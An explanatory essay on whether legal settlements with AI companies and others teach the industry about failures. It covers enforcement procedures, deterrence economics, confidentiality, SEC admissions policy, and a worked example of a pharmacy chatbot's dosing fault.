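# Do Negotiated Settlements Teach the AI Industry Anything About Failures?

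## What a settlement is, and what it would mean to learn from one

A negotiated settlement is an agreement that ends a legal case or investigation without a judgment after trial. Most enforcement against companies ends in one. The company typically pays money and promises to change its conduct, often without admitting that it did anything wrong, and the payment is often small relative to its revenue. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence now sign settlements too, with regulators and with people who say an AI product hurt them. Do these settlements discourage misconduct, and can others learn from them what failed and how to prevent it?

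In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families who linked the chatbots to teenagers' suicides and psychological harm. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed no details and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. An engineer at a rival company could not have learned from those filings which safeguard had failed.

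### From investigation to agreement

One well-documented settlement process is that of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and antitrust. Its investigations are usually not public, according to an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). Staff can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint, and the company can contest it or sign a consent agreement "without admitting liability".

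The bargaining often starts well before that. According to a US government note for the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), talks can begin at any stage, even during litigation, and run for weeks or months. Agency staff generally write the first draft. The company reads the proposed complaint, signs, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners vote, publish the papers for 30 days of public comment, and vote again. Virtually every proposed order becomes final as the parties negotiated it, apart from minor changes, according to the note.

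Both sides have good reasons to avoid a trial. The agency gets its remedy sooner, without the risk of losing. The company learns exactly what it may and may not do, and can bargain for exceptions that suit its business. It has more at stake in a criminal case, where a conviction can lose it government contracts and hurt employees and shareholders who had nothing to do with the crime. Other developers who might repeat the mistake take no part in these talks. The officials do claim that antitrust settlements benefit the public, but the benefit they cite is legal guidance on how the agencies interpret the law.

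### Five ways to end a case

A **consent order** is a settlement that an agency or court issues as a binding order. The FTC can issue its own or file one in court, as it did with Air AI, which it accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and about what its services could do. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but required only $50,000 because the defendants could not pay the full amount. In a **deferred prosecution agreement (DPA)**, prosecutors file criminal charges but drop them if the company meets agreed conditions for a set period, usually two or three years according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*. A **non-prosecution agreement (NPA)** is a similar deal in which prosecutors file no charges. In a **guilty plea**, the company admits the crime and a court convicts it. A **private settlement** is a contract between a company and the people suing it.

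| Form | Who signs | What a judge reviews | What the public can read | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent order | Company and agency | Nothing, if the agency issues it; if a court does, whether it serves the public interest | Complaint and order, often with an explanation | Civil penalties, or contempt of court |
| DPA | Company and prosecutors | Whether to pause the deadline for trial; hardly ever the terms | Charge, agreement and usually a statement of facts | Prosecution on the charge already filed |
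| NPA | Company and prosecutors | Nothing, unless a charge is already pending | Usually the agreement and a statement of facts | Prosecution on a new or revived charge |
| Guilty plea | Company and prosecutors | The plea agreement, which the judge can reject | Charge, plea and supporting facts | Further punishment by the court |
| Private settlement | Company and claimants | Usually nothing; the terms, in many cases involving children | The lawsuit, seldom the terms | A claim on the contract, or a reopened case |

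The Character.AI cases show how little a private settlement can add to the public record, even when judges are involved. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that a Florida court dismissed one suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise their deal or reopen the case. Judges still had to approve the agreements, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026), but no court document disclosed their terms.

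Consent orders are usually **no-admit settlements**, in which the company does not admit the alleged facts or violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also used to forbid settling defendants from publicly denying its allegations. It dropped that ban in May 2026 but kept the no-admit option, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026). FTC orders in non-merger cases generally last 20 years, though the agency's chair has suggested basing the length on how severe the conduct was and how likely it is to recur, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

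Judges have little say over DPAs. The Dutch aerospace company Fokker reported its own suspected illegal sales to Iran, Sudan and Burma, and a trial judge refused to approve the resulting DPA, partly because it relied on self-reporting instead of an independent monitor. (A monitor is an outsider appointed under a settlement, and paid by the company, to check that it complies.) An appeals court overruled the judge in 2016, holding that courts may not reject a DPA because they find its charges or conditions inadequate. A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, criticises that ruling as broader than the statute required. In a separate opinion in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.*, the appeals judge Pooler (2017) objects that prosecutors alone decide whether the company kept its promises, which lets them act as "prosecutor, jury, and judge".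 Pooler did not want to abolish DPAs, since an indictment alone can destroy a company, but asked Congress to consider giving courts real power to review them.

Boeing has negotiated all three forms of criminal settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In January 2021, prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, the model involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. They filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) the same day. In May 2024, they declared that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In May 2025, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) and asked the court to dismiss the charge.

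This time the judge agreed, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025). He thought he could not refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The victims' families went to the Fifth Circuit, which held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The judge therefore had the power to reject a guilty plea but not to stop a more lenient agreement in the same case.

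How much the public learns also depends on the form of the settlement. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* tell prosecutors to include an agreed statement of facts wherever possible and, barring exceptional circumstances, to publish the agreement. This gives the public far more information than a private settlement normally does. But the statement of facts covers the criminal conduct, and what happened afterwards may stay confidential. According to the law firm Skadden (2017), an appeals court ruled in 2017, in a case about the bank HSBC, that the public had no presumptive right of access to the monitor's report under a DPA. This matters for learning because a monitor's report is an obvious place to look for evidence that a repair worked.

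DPAs and NPAs are also a fairly small share of corporate criminal resolutions. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's tally, lists 74 such resolutions in 2025, including eight DPAs and six NPAs. Guilty pleas made up about three quarters of its total for 2022 to 2025. Some companies get a declination, a decision not to prosecute, and in March 2026 the Department of Justice made that the normal outcome for companies that report themselves, cooperate and repair the damage. This policy may well bring more misconduct to prosecutors' attention, but not necessarily to the public's, because declination letters, as Gibson Dunn notes, typically give only brief facts.

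### Fear and information

Specific deterrence is a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the company that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on other companies. The Department of Justice expects both from criminal charges. It says that a prosecution may change the charged company's culture, and that other companies "are likely to take immediate remedial steps" when the misconduct is widespread in their industry. These are statements of policy, and whether companies react this way is an empirical question.

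Settling can also leave a regulator with less power over other companies. If the FTC litigates a consumer case before its own tribunal and wins a final order, it can later seek civil penalties from other companies that knew the practice was unlawful and did it anyway, but it can't do this on the basis of a consent order.

Learning is different from either kind of deterrence. A company can be frightened by a rival's large fine and respond by hiring more lawyers, adding a disclaimer, or withdrawing a useful feature, without knowing whether its own product has the same fault. An engineer's frank account of a failure, even one that cost nobody any money, can enable a company to fix the same fault that afternoon. Ideally a settlement would both deter and inform, but success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

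What a second developer needs is usable safety knowledge: public information that lets another developer or user recognise a failure, understand its cause and prevent it. Five questions test for it:

1. What happened?
2. Why did it happen?
3. How often did it happen?
4. What did the company change?
5. What shows that the change works?

Consider an invented case. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers parents' questions about medicines. The chatbot gives wrong doses, a child ends up in hospital, and a regulator investigates. The chain settles on these terms:

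> The Company neither admits nor denies the allegations. It will pay $2 million. It will not misrepresent the accuracy of its health information. It will maintain a comprehensive safety programme appropriate to its size, and will report on it to the agency every year for 20 years.

A rival can learn from this that giving wrong health information may cost $2 million, which might be a useful deterrent. None of the five questions has an answer. Even on safety, the company has only promised to have a programme, and the yearly reports go to the agency.

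Now suppose the same settlement, with the same payment, carried an attachment:

> From March to June the chatbot told some parents to give about twice the correct dose of a children's painkiller. Pharmacies sell it in two strengths, 120 and 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres. Our software cut each leaflet into short passages before the model read it, and this separated the dose table from the line stating the strength. The model then gave the volume for the weaker product to parents holding the stronger one. We checked 40,000 logged answers about children's doses and found this error in 520. The software now keeps each table with its strength, and the chatbot asks for the strength on the label before it gives a volume. On the same 40,000 questions the new version made the error 12 times. On 2,000 new questions from outside pharmacists it made the error once. We have published the new questions.

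The account gives all five answers, and other people can act on them. Any developer whose software splits documents into passages now has a specific fault to look for, whether the documents are drug leaflets, tax tables or machine manuals. At an error rate of 1.3 percent, a tester who tried 20 questions would probably have missed the fault. Twelve errors remained after the repair, so a rival that copied it could not assume the problem was gone. The rival can use the published questions to test its own product instead of trusting the pharmacy chain. The chain has not admitted breaking any law, although claimants in other lawsuits might still find the account useful.

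The bare version may still be sound legal work. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. To win on that theory, a regulator would have to show that the chain led parents to trust its dosing advice and that the advice was unreliable. It would not have to find out how the software cut up the leaflets. An investigation can therefore succeed completely as law enforcement without examining why the advice was unreliable.

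### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic and legal theory can help predict when a settlement should deter violations and when a company has reason to keep quiet, but these predictions are only as good as their assumptions. Statistical studies of repeat offending provide evidence about specific deterrence, but they count only detected violations, and a company under a settlement may be watched more closely than its rivals. Studies of publicity and of neighbouring companies provide evidence about general deterrence and sometimes about learning. But if a factory becomes safer after a nearby competitor's fine makes the news, its managers may have acted from fear or from new information, and researchers can seldom tell which from outcome data alone.

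The most direct evidence of what can be learned from AI settlements is their text, because anyone can check it against the five questions. The text shows what was made public, but not how much more the investigators knew. Comparing a settlement with a technical accident investigation reveals more when both concern similar failures, because the legal process can then be compared directly with the search for causes. There are few such pairs, however, so they cannot establish how often the pattern holds. Incident databases and mandatory reports provide another comparison by showing what outsiders can find out about an AI failure when no enforcement case produces an account of it.

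## What economic and legal theory predicts

Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping legally required safety tests. It thinks there is a one in five chance that a regulator will find out and make it pay. How large must the payment be before the company is better off running the tests?

The usual way to answer goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) restated it in the terms of modern economics. An offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the large literature that followed. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of paying it, then a fine deters a company that is neutral about risk only if

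> p × F ≥ G

If the gain G is $10 million and the probability of being caught p is 0.2, the fine F must reach $50 million for the expected fine to equal the gain. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, which leaves the company $9.8 million ahead on average. Better detection wouldn't make a $1 million fine a deterrent, because the company would still be $9 million ahead if the regulator caught it every time. Taking back the profit isn't enough either, because a company that hands over its $10 million one time in five still keeps $8 million on average.

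Revenue doesn't appear in this condition, so a fine can be tiny relative to a company's revenue, as people often complain, and still deter. A $50 million fine would deter this violation even at a company with sales of $100 billion, where it is 0.05 percent of revenue, while a $5 million fine would not deter it at a start-up, even if it equaled a whole year's sales. Size matters mainly because a large company can often gain more from a violation, and because a small one may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it. The FTC ran into this inability to pay with Air AI.

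Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of being caught. If that probability is one in five, a company that causes $30 million of harm would face a fine of $150 million. Its expected fine would be $30 million, so it would go ahead only if it gained more than that. The fine therefore isn't meant to prevent every violation, and they note that some writers object to counting an offender's gain as a social benefit at all. They also accept some under-deterrence because catching offenders costs money.

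### Settling, reputation and personal liability

A settlement changes F. Suppose the fine at trial would be $50 million, the agency has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost the company $4 million and the agency $2 million. The company expects a trial to cost it $34 million, and the agency expects to net $28 million. Both would prefer any payment between those figures to a trial, and if they split the difference, the company pays $31 million.

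When the company was deciding whether to skip the tests, it faced a one in five chance of detection. Its expected penalty was therefore $6.2 million if it would settle and $6.8 million if it would go to trial, and neither was enough to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that settlements weaken deterrence, but that the state may be able to compensate with higher sanctions. In this example, the fine at trial would have to be about $82 million to produce a $50 million settlement. The shortfall comes mostly from the agency's risk of losing at trial and only slightly from the discount for settling.

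Damage to a company's reputation can make up for a fine that is too small to deter. If the settlement also costs the company R in lost business, the condition becomes p × (F + R) ≥ G, and a $1 million fine deters if R is at least $49 million. A loss that large is plausible when customers hear what happened, care about it and can buy elsewhere. It is much less plausible when the people harmed are not the customers, as with job applicants whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. If the press exposed the failure long before the regulator acted, the company may already have lost most of that business, so the settlement would add little.

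Personal liability matters because executives make a company's decisions. An executive who expects a $500,000 bonus for an early launch, and who sees the same one in five chance of trouble, would have to face a personal loss of $2.5 million to be deterred. Fining the executive instead of the company may achieve nothing, because the two can shift the fine between them by contract. But Polinsky and Shavell argue that a prison sentence may deter employees whom their employer can't control, since the company can only threaten their pay and their jobs. Prison adds to deterrence only if prosecutors can identify who was responsible, which may be hard when a dozen teams contributed to a piece of software.

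### When a fine becomes a price

So far we have assumed that the company knows p and F. Real companies have to estimate them, and they act on those estimates. A settlement gives them information to base their estimates on, and they may revise them downwards.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. For the first four weeks, they only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late arrivals at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the average over the next four weeks was about 19. At the four centres without a fine, the weekly average fell from 10 to about 8 over the study.

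Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation for why the fine made parents later is that it gave them information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was late too often might have faced something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once there was a fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen. This also explains why they didn't become punctual again when the fine ended, since they still knew the centre was lenient.

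This result does not transfer directly to corporations. The fine was small, detection was certain, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine might have stopped lateness altogether. Parents may also have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until they could pay for it, and corporate lawyers probably feel less guilt to begin with. But the explanation about information seems to fit companies quite well, especially in a field where regulators have brought few cases.

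Suppose AI developers think their regulator is equally likely to be tough, and demand $100 million, or mild, and accept $1 million. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected penalty is $10.1 million, just enough to deter a violation worth $10 million. The regulator then settles its first case for $1 million. A rival that concludes the regulator is mild now expects a penalty of only $200,000, so the settlement has weakened general deterrence even though it punished one company.

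### Why the company stays silent

A company that settles could also publish what went wrong. Its explanation would be close to what economists call a public good, because any number of companies can use it without using it up, and nobody can charge them for it once it is public. Private companies tend to produce too little of such goods.

Suppose nine rivals use the same technique as a company that has just settled. Each has a 5 percent yearly chance of a $20 million accident, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. A full account of the failure would let each rival halve that risk, saving $500,000 a year each, or $4.5 million in total. But the account would also help other injured people sue the settling company, which would cost it $3 million. The company would bear all of that cost and receive none of the savings, so it stays silent, although disclosure would leave the ten companies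 together $1.5 million better off in the first year alone.

If anything, that understates the case for disclosure. Much of the $3 million would presumably go to people the company had injured, so the company's loss is largely not a loss to society.

The nine rivals could in principle buy the explanation. If each paid $400,000, the settling company would receive $3.6 million, more than enough to cover its lawsuits, and each rival would still gain more than it paid. But each would prefer to let the other eight pay. They also can't judge what the explanation is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. And the settling company may not want to make its competitors safer, whatever they offer.

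*Information and Externalities in Sequential Litigation* (Hua and Spier, 2005) finds the same problem with going to court. It models a plaintiff who sues one defendant after an accident and may later suffer accidents caused by others, who watch the first case and adjust their precautions. In the model, the plaintiff and the first defendant, taken together, have too little incentive to create public information through litigation, since part of the benefit goes to people outside the case.

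Regulators can at least get companies to report failures to them. Polinsky and Shavell show that a discount for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence. An offender who faces a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine will confess if the fine for confessing is $99. In the example of the skipped tests, with a $50 million fine, the regulator could charge a company that reported itself slightly under $10 million. Early reports save investigative work and can allow someone to contain the harm, but they don't help the nine rivals unless the regulator passes the information on.

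### Paying for silence

If other victims might sue, the person already suing can sell the company their silence. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models a company that has injured one person and may have injured another, who doesn't yet realise that the company was responsible. In the model, a trial is certain to alert the second victim, an open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential settlement is less likely still.

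Suppose a second lawsuit would cost the company $10 million, and its probability is 50 percent after an open settlement and 10 percent after a confidential one. Secrecy then lowers the expected cost from $5 million to $1 million, so the first victim can demand up to $4 million extra for keeping quiet. In effect, that extra money comes from the second victim, who may never find out.

Daughety and Reinganum illustrate the bargain with a case against Xerox. Two families claimed that discharges from a plant in New York State had made them ill and that one teenage girl had developed a rare cancer. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them, without admitting liability. The judge sealed the court records and barred the families and their lawyers from discussing the matter publicly.

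Under some conditions in the model, companies that expect no further claims settle openly if their defence is weak and go to trial if it is strong. Those that expect more claims settle in secret, so outsiders would hear least about the failures with the most victims.

Even so, Daughety and Reinganum don't recommend a general ban on secret settlements. When secrecy is allowed, more cases usually settle, the average victim sometimes gains, and companies don't necessarily take less care. But they acknowledge that their model leaves out continuing risks of harm. That omission is serious here because the nine rivals are still selling a product with the same fault.

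They also assume at first that the company's blame in one case is unrelated to its blame in the next. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, drop that assumption and make the company equally culpable in both cases. The outcome of the first case now gives the second victim evidence about the company as well as a reason to suspect it. In this version, the average victim loses from confidentiality and the average defendant gains. This version probably fits AI products better, since many thousands of people may use the same software with the same fault.

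Their example this time is a suit by 178 residents of two trailer parks in North Carolina, who accused the oil company Conoco of letting petrol leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the agreement. A clerk then accidentally gave a copy to a newspaper reporter. The court held the reporter and the newspaper in contempt and based the civil penalty on what publication was likely to cost Conoco in other lawsuits. Conoco faced more than fifty similar claims at the time. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

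Daughety and Reinganum argue in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) that secret settlements make products more dangerous on average. In their model, a company sells a product, learns from complaints how safe it is, and decides whether to replace it. If settlements are open, customers can see the accident record and will pay less for a riskier product, so the company has to consider their losses as well as its own. It replaces the product once the accident rate exceeds the expected rate of a new one by more than t / (N × L), where t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers, and L is the combined loss to the company and customer from each accident. With a $1 million replacement, 1,000 customers and a loss of $100,000 per accident, that margin is one percentage point.

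If settlements are confidential, only the company sees all the complaints. Customers have to infer safety from the price, and injured people can't pool their evidence, so fewer of them can prove a case. The company's products are then less safe on average. Secrecy may also reduce sales because it makes customers wary. If outside auditors can verify a company's openness cheaply enough, the company may choose openness because it is more profitable.

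*Trial Incentives in Sequential Litigation* (Bernhardt and Lee, 2015) shows that a company may want to fight the first case in court because a win would discourage later plaintiffs, especially if it expects meritless claims. This gives the public more trials to learn from, but companies would tend to take to trial the cases they thought they could win.

These models all describe private lawsuits, whereas regulators usually publish their settlements. A company can still bargain with a regulator over how much the published documents reveal. An agency that cares mostly about the size of the payment and the speed of the case has little reason to insist on a detailed account, while one that cares about the nine rivals does. Economists can't say with much confidence which kind is typical because, as Polinsky and Shavell remark, they have hardly studied what prosecutors try to maximise.

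### Would trials do better?

The best-known legal attack on settlement is *Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss. He argues that settlement, like plea bargaining, clears the court's calendar, but "justice may not be done". In his view, many lawsuits are between parties with very unequal means, while supporters of settlement picture a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal means. An injured worker who sues a large corporation may need the money now and lack the means to estimate what the claim is worth or to pay for a trial. The corporation can work out what a trial would cost the worker and reduce its offer by that amount.

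That argument applies less to a government agency, which can usually wait. Fiss's doubts about consent apply to both kinds of case. When an organisation settles, it isn't clear that the person who signs speaks for everyone affected. His example is a chief executive who settles to avoid embarrassing disclosures about how the company is run, although its shareholders might benefit from them. Fiss also argues that a court has a public job, to interpret the law and give it effect, which it can't do if the parties settle first.

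Fiss's essay was still drawing replies 25 years later, at a 2009 symposium at Fordham University. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff argue that settlement can serve the public as well as the parties. In *Three Things To Be Against*, Moffitt calls for a more nuanced position than being for or against settlement.

Another reply to Fiss, a practical one, is that trials are a poor source of information about failures. They are too rare to explain more than a few failures. They are also slow, and a verdict four years after an accident may concern software that nobody uses any more. Verdicts are often uninformative too, because a jury can find a company liable without explaining which component failed or why.

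Trials can put engineers under oath and internal documents on the public record, which the parties to a settlement seldom volunteer to do. A settlement could include a fuller technical account than any verdict would, but the parties have little reason to write one. How much the industry learns therefore depends less on whether a case settles or goes to trial than on whether someone with an interest in the explanation can insist on it.

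### What the evidence could contradict

If companies respond to expected penalties, those that pay large fines should offend again less often than those that pay token ones. Researchers can rarely observe what a company gains from an offense or its chance of being caught, so they have to compare repeat offending after larger and smaller sanctions. Finding no difference would count against the idea that modest increases help, but it wouldn't refute the theory, since even the larger fines might be too small.

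Rivals should respond to how a settlement differs from what they expected, becoming more careful if it is harsher and less careful if it is milder. A study that averages over both kinds of settlement could find no effect even if every company was paying close attention.

Disclosure theory predicts that settlement papers will be vaguest when many other victims could still sue, and more detailed when no claims remain or the facts are already public. A detailed technical account from a company with dozens of lawsuits pending would be evidence against the theory, unless a regulator had required the account or given the company something valuable in return.

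Rivals should also respond differently to fear than to information. Companies that have learned the cause of a failure should fix that fault, and companies whose products can't have it should carry on as before. If the second group also becomes more careful, or if companies start following rules unrelated to the case more strictly, fear is the more likely explanation.

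## Whether it matters that the company admits the facts

Suppose the pharmacy chain with the faulty chatbot had signed its bare settlement with only one sentence changed: "The Company admits that it gave some parents wrong doses and that this broke the law." Its lawyers would probably have fought harder over that sentence than over the $2 million payment, because other people could use the admission against the company.

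### What an admission can cost

The family of another poisoned child would normally have to prove that the chatbot gave a wrong dose. If the company has already admitted it in a signed public document, the family's lawyer can generally show that admission to the jury.

Losing at trial is even worse for a company than admitting the facts. Under the doctrine of issue preclusion, a party that disputes a fact in court and loses usually can't dispute it again in a later case, even against a different opponent. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let shareholders use this doctrine against the company Parklane Hosiery, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proved at trial that the company had misled them. A settlement usually doesn't have this effect, because no court has decided the facts. If the company admits the facts in a settlement, later claimants gain strong evidence, though the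 company can still try to explain it away. They gain very little from a settlement without an admission.

Another rule protects settlement negotiations. In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use an offer to settle a disputed claim, or what the parties said while negotiating, to prove that the claim is valid. Otherwise, a company that offered $1 million to end a weak case would be giving its opponent evidence. The rule has exceptions, and courts differ on how far it covers a finished settlement when someone else wants to use it, so a careful lawyer won't rely on it to keep a published admission out of evidence.

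An admission can also threaten a company's insurance and government contracts. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and under some wordings an admission is enough for the insurer to stop paying. US agencies can bar a dishonest company from federal contracts, and an admission may supply the evidence they need. Both risks are much lower if the company admits only that its software had a fault than if it admits that it knew about the fault.

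An admission can also hurt people who never signed it. Winship and Robbennolt, in *An Empirical Study of Admissions in SEC Settlements*, describe a lawyer, Michael French, who admitted to the SEC that he had helped hide trades offshore. His admissions reportedly came up in the trial of his former clients, the Wyly brothers. One of the brothers complained of a "deal with the devil".

### The settlement a judge refused

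The SEC had long let defendants settle without admitting anything. In 1972 it also barred them from publicly denying the allegations. The SEC wanted to avoid the impression that it was punishing people for things that had not happened, according to its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026). Defendants could still contest the facts in testimony and in lawsuits that didn't involve the SEC.

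In October 2011 the SEC sued Citigroup over a billion-dollar mortgage fund. It alleged that the bank told investors an independent adviser had chosen the fund's assets, when Citigroup had helped pick many of them and then bet against them. Citigroup made about $160 million, and investors lost more than $700 million. On the same day the two sides proposed a $285 million settlement, made up of the $160 million profit, $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty. Citigroup neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

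In *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc*, Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, refused to approve the deal because nobody had proved or admitted any facts by which he could judge it. He wrote that an allegation a company neither admits nor denies "is simply that, an allegation". Investors couldn't use it as evidence, and an earlier appeals court ruling barred them from citing the SEC's complaint in their own. The SEC had accused Citigroup only of negligence, which isn't enough for a private securities fraud claim.

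Rakoff called the penalty "pocket change", and a rough calculation of its deterrent effect partly supports him. If we count the interest as part of the gain, Citigroup would have paid one and a half times what it made, which deters only a bank that thinks it has at least a two in three chance of having to pay. But the investors' losses were more than seven times the penalty, so an admission that helped them recover even a fifth of those losses would have cost Citigroup more than the penalty.

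He also compared two complaints that the SEC filed on the same day, one against Citigroup, which was settling, and one against an employee, Brian Stoker, who was not. The Stoker complaint alleged that Citigroup knew the fund would be hard to sell if the bank disclosed its plan to bet against the assets. The complaint against the bank left out some of that language, so anyone who read only the settled case got a less complete account.

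Many people thought Rakoff was demanding admissions. Fortune's *The judge who slapped Citi* (2011) warned that companies would usually do better to fight than to make one, and that the SEC lacked the staff to try so many cases. The Second Circuit overruled Rakoff in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2014). Judge Pooler, who later criticised the lack of judicial control over DPAs, wrote that a judge has no legal basis for requiring a company to admit liability, and that the choice belongs to the SEC. The lawyer appointed by the court to defend Rakoff's order said Rakoff had never required an admission. The court faulted him for insisting that the SEC establish the truth of its allegations. The law firm Goodwin's *Second Circuit Chooses Pragmatism* (2014) quotes the court's reason: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are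 primarily about pragmatism."

### What defendants admitted when the SEC asked

By then the SEC had changed its policy on its own. In June 2013 its chair, Mary Jo White, told staff in a memo to seek more admissions, even where this prevented a quick resolution, according to NYU's *Admissions of Guilt to the SEC under Chair Jay Clayton*. That September she named four kinds of case in which an admission might be appropriate:

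- the conduct harmed many investors or was otherwise egregious;
- it put the market or investors at significant risk;
- an admission would help investors decide whom to deal with;
- a recital of clear facts would send the market an important message.

Only the last two have much to do with informing anybody.

Winship and Robbennolt searched the SEC's public releases for settlements with admissions announced in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, and read the agreements. They found 96 settlements, covering 123 defendants (58 individuals and 65 organisations). All but 12 came after White's announcement, so the policy had an effect, but a small one. In fiscal years 2014 to 2017, settlements with admissions made up 2.6 percent of the SEC's enforcement actions, or between 3 and 4 percent a year excluding the follow-up proceedings that add sanctions to an earlier case.

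| What the defendant admitted | Settlements | Share of the 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts | 95 | 99% |
| Breaking the law, in general or specific terms | 62 | 65% |
| Breaking a specific legal provision | 23 | 24% |
| A state of mind, such as knowledge or intent | 50 | 52% |
| Recklessness in particular | 18 | 19% |

Critics accused the SEC of picking on small defendants, and the study partly supports them. Defendants paid less than $1 million in 44 of the settlements, and most of those defendants were individuals. But seven of the ten largest SEC settlements with public companies between 2010 and 2016 included some kind of admission. JPMorgan, which had lost $6 billion on one London trader's bets, admitted that senior managers knew the bank's traders had valued their positions $275 million above independent prices.

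Only eight of the 96 settlements overlapped with a private securities class action against the same defendant, as we would expect if companies refuse to admit facts while other victims can sue. But Winship and Robbennolt don't give the figure for comparable no-admit settlements, so we can't tell whether eight is high or low.

*Admissions in SEC Enforcement Cases* (Rosenfeld, 2017) notes that the SEC went on reporting record enforcement numbers under the policy, although many people had predicted fewer settlements and more litigation. Some cases did become harder to settle. The SEC said that its 2016 case against the City of Miami went to trial mainly because the city would not make admissions. Ontario's securities regulator used to require admissions in every settlement but stopped because the requirement delayed cases without changing how they ended, as Winship explains in Corporate Crime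 Reporter's *Verity Winship on Denials and Admissions in SEC Civil Enforcement*.

### Does an admission deter?

Admitting the facts can matter because it adds the cost of later lawsuits to the penalty, but the company will want something in return. In the earlier example, the company had a 60 percent chance of losing at trial and expected a trial to cost it $34 million. Suppose it would lose another $10 million in private suits if it lost the trial or admitted the facts, but would avoid those suits if it settled without admitting them.

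The company now expects a trial to cost it $40 million, and the agency still expects to net $28 million. If they split the difference, a settlement without an admission costs the company $34 million. With an admission, the company would pay the agency at most $30 million, so they settle at $29 million and the company's total cost is $39 million.

The admission therefore costs the company a net $5 million, because the lawsuits cost it $10 million and the fine fell by $5 million. With a one in five chance of detection, the expected penalty rises from $6.8 million to $7.8 million, which still doesn't deter a violation worth $10 million. But injured people get $10 million they would otherwise have gone without. If the private lawsuits would cost more than $15 million, no settlement payment is acceptable to both the company and the agency, so they go to trial, unless the agency values the admission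 enough to accept less money than it expects to win.

Winship and Robbennolt, drawing on research about apologies and trust, also suggest that a company that accepts it did wrong may be more likely to reform. Their data can't test this, because they recorded what defendants signed and not how anyone behaved afterwards. A simple comparison of later conduct would mislead anyway, since the SEC was supposed to seek admissions in the worst cases. Admissions can also come with very different penalties. In 2010 the bank Goldman Sachs settled a case over a fund similar to Citigroup's. It acknowledged "a mistake" in its marketing materials and paid a penalty about 36 times its profit. If Goldman was more careful afterwards, the penalty would explain the change at least as well as the acknowledgement.

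### Does an admission inform?

An admission can be legally complete without including any technical detail. In one of the 96 settlements, a defendant named John Masiz admitted breaking two provisions of securities law but admitted no underlying facts. In two others, the defendants admitted only that a hearing officer had determined that they broke the law. None of these admissions is enough to answer even the first of the five questions. The pharmacy chain's admission at the start of this section is slightly more useful because it includes the fact that some doses were wrong, but a rival still couldn't use it to find the fault.

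Winship and Robbennolt, on the other hand, point out that settlements without admissions still come with detailed factual allegations, and they doubt that people outside the case notice whether the company admitted anything. Engineers can often use an allegation without an admission. If a regulator alleged that the pharmacy chain's software had separated dose tables from the lines stating the strength, a rival could test its own product for the same fault that day. An admission makes an account more reliable, and that matters most for facts outsiders can't check, such as how often the failure occurred or what managers knew.

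Some of the most mundane admissions may have been the most useful to engineers. Four settlements involved firms that had sent the SEC faulty trading data because of coding and human errors. One of them, Citigroup, had sent incomplete data for 15 years. Critics complained that the SEC was extracting admissions in "cases that simply involve bad paperwork", but other companies can learn from a software error that lasts 15 years if the settlement explains it.

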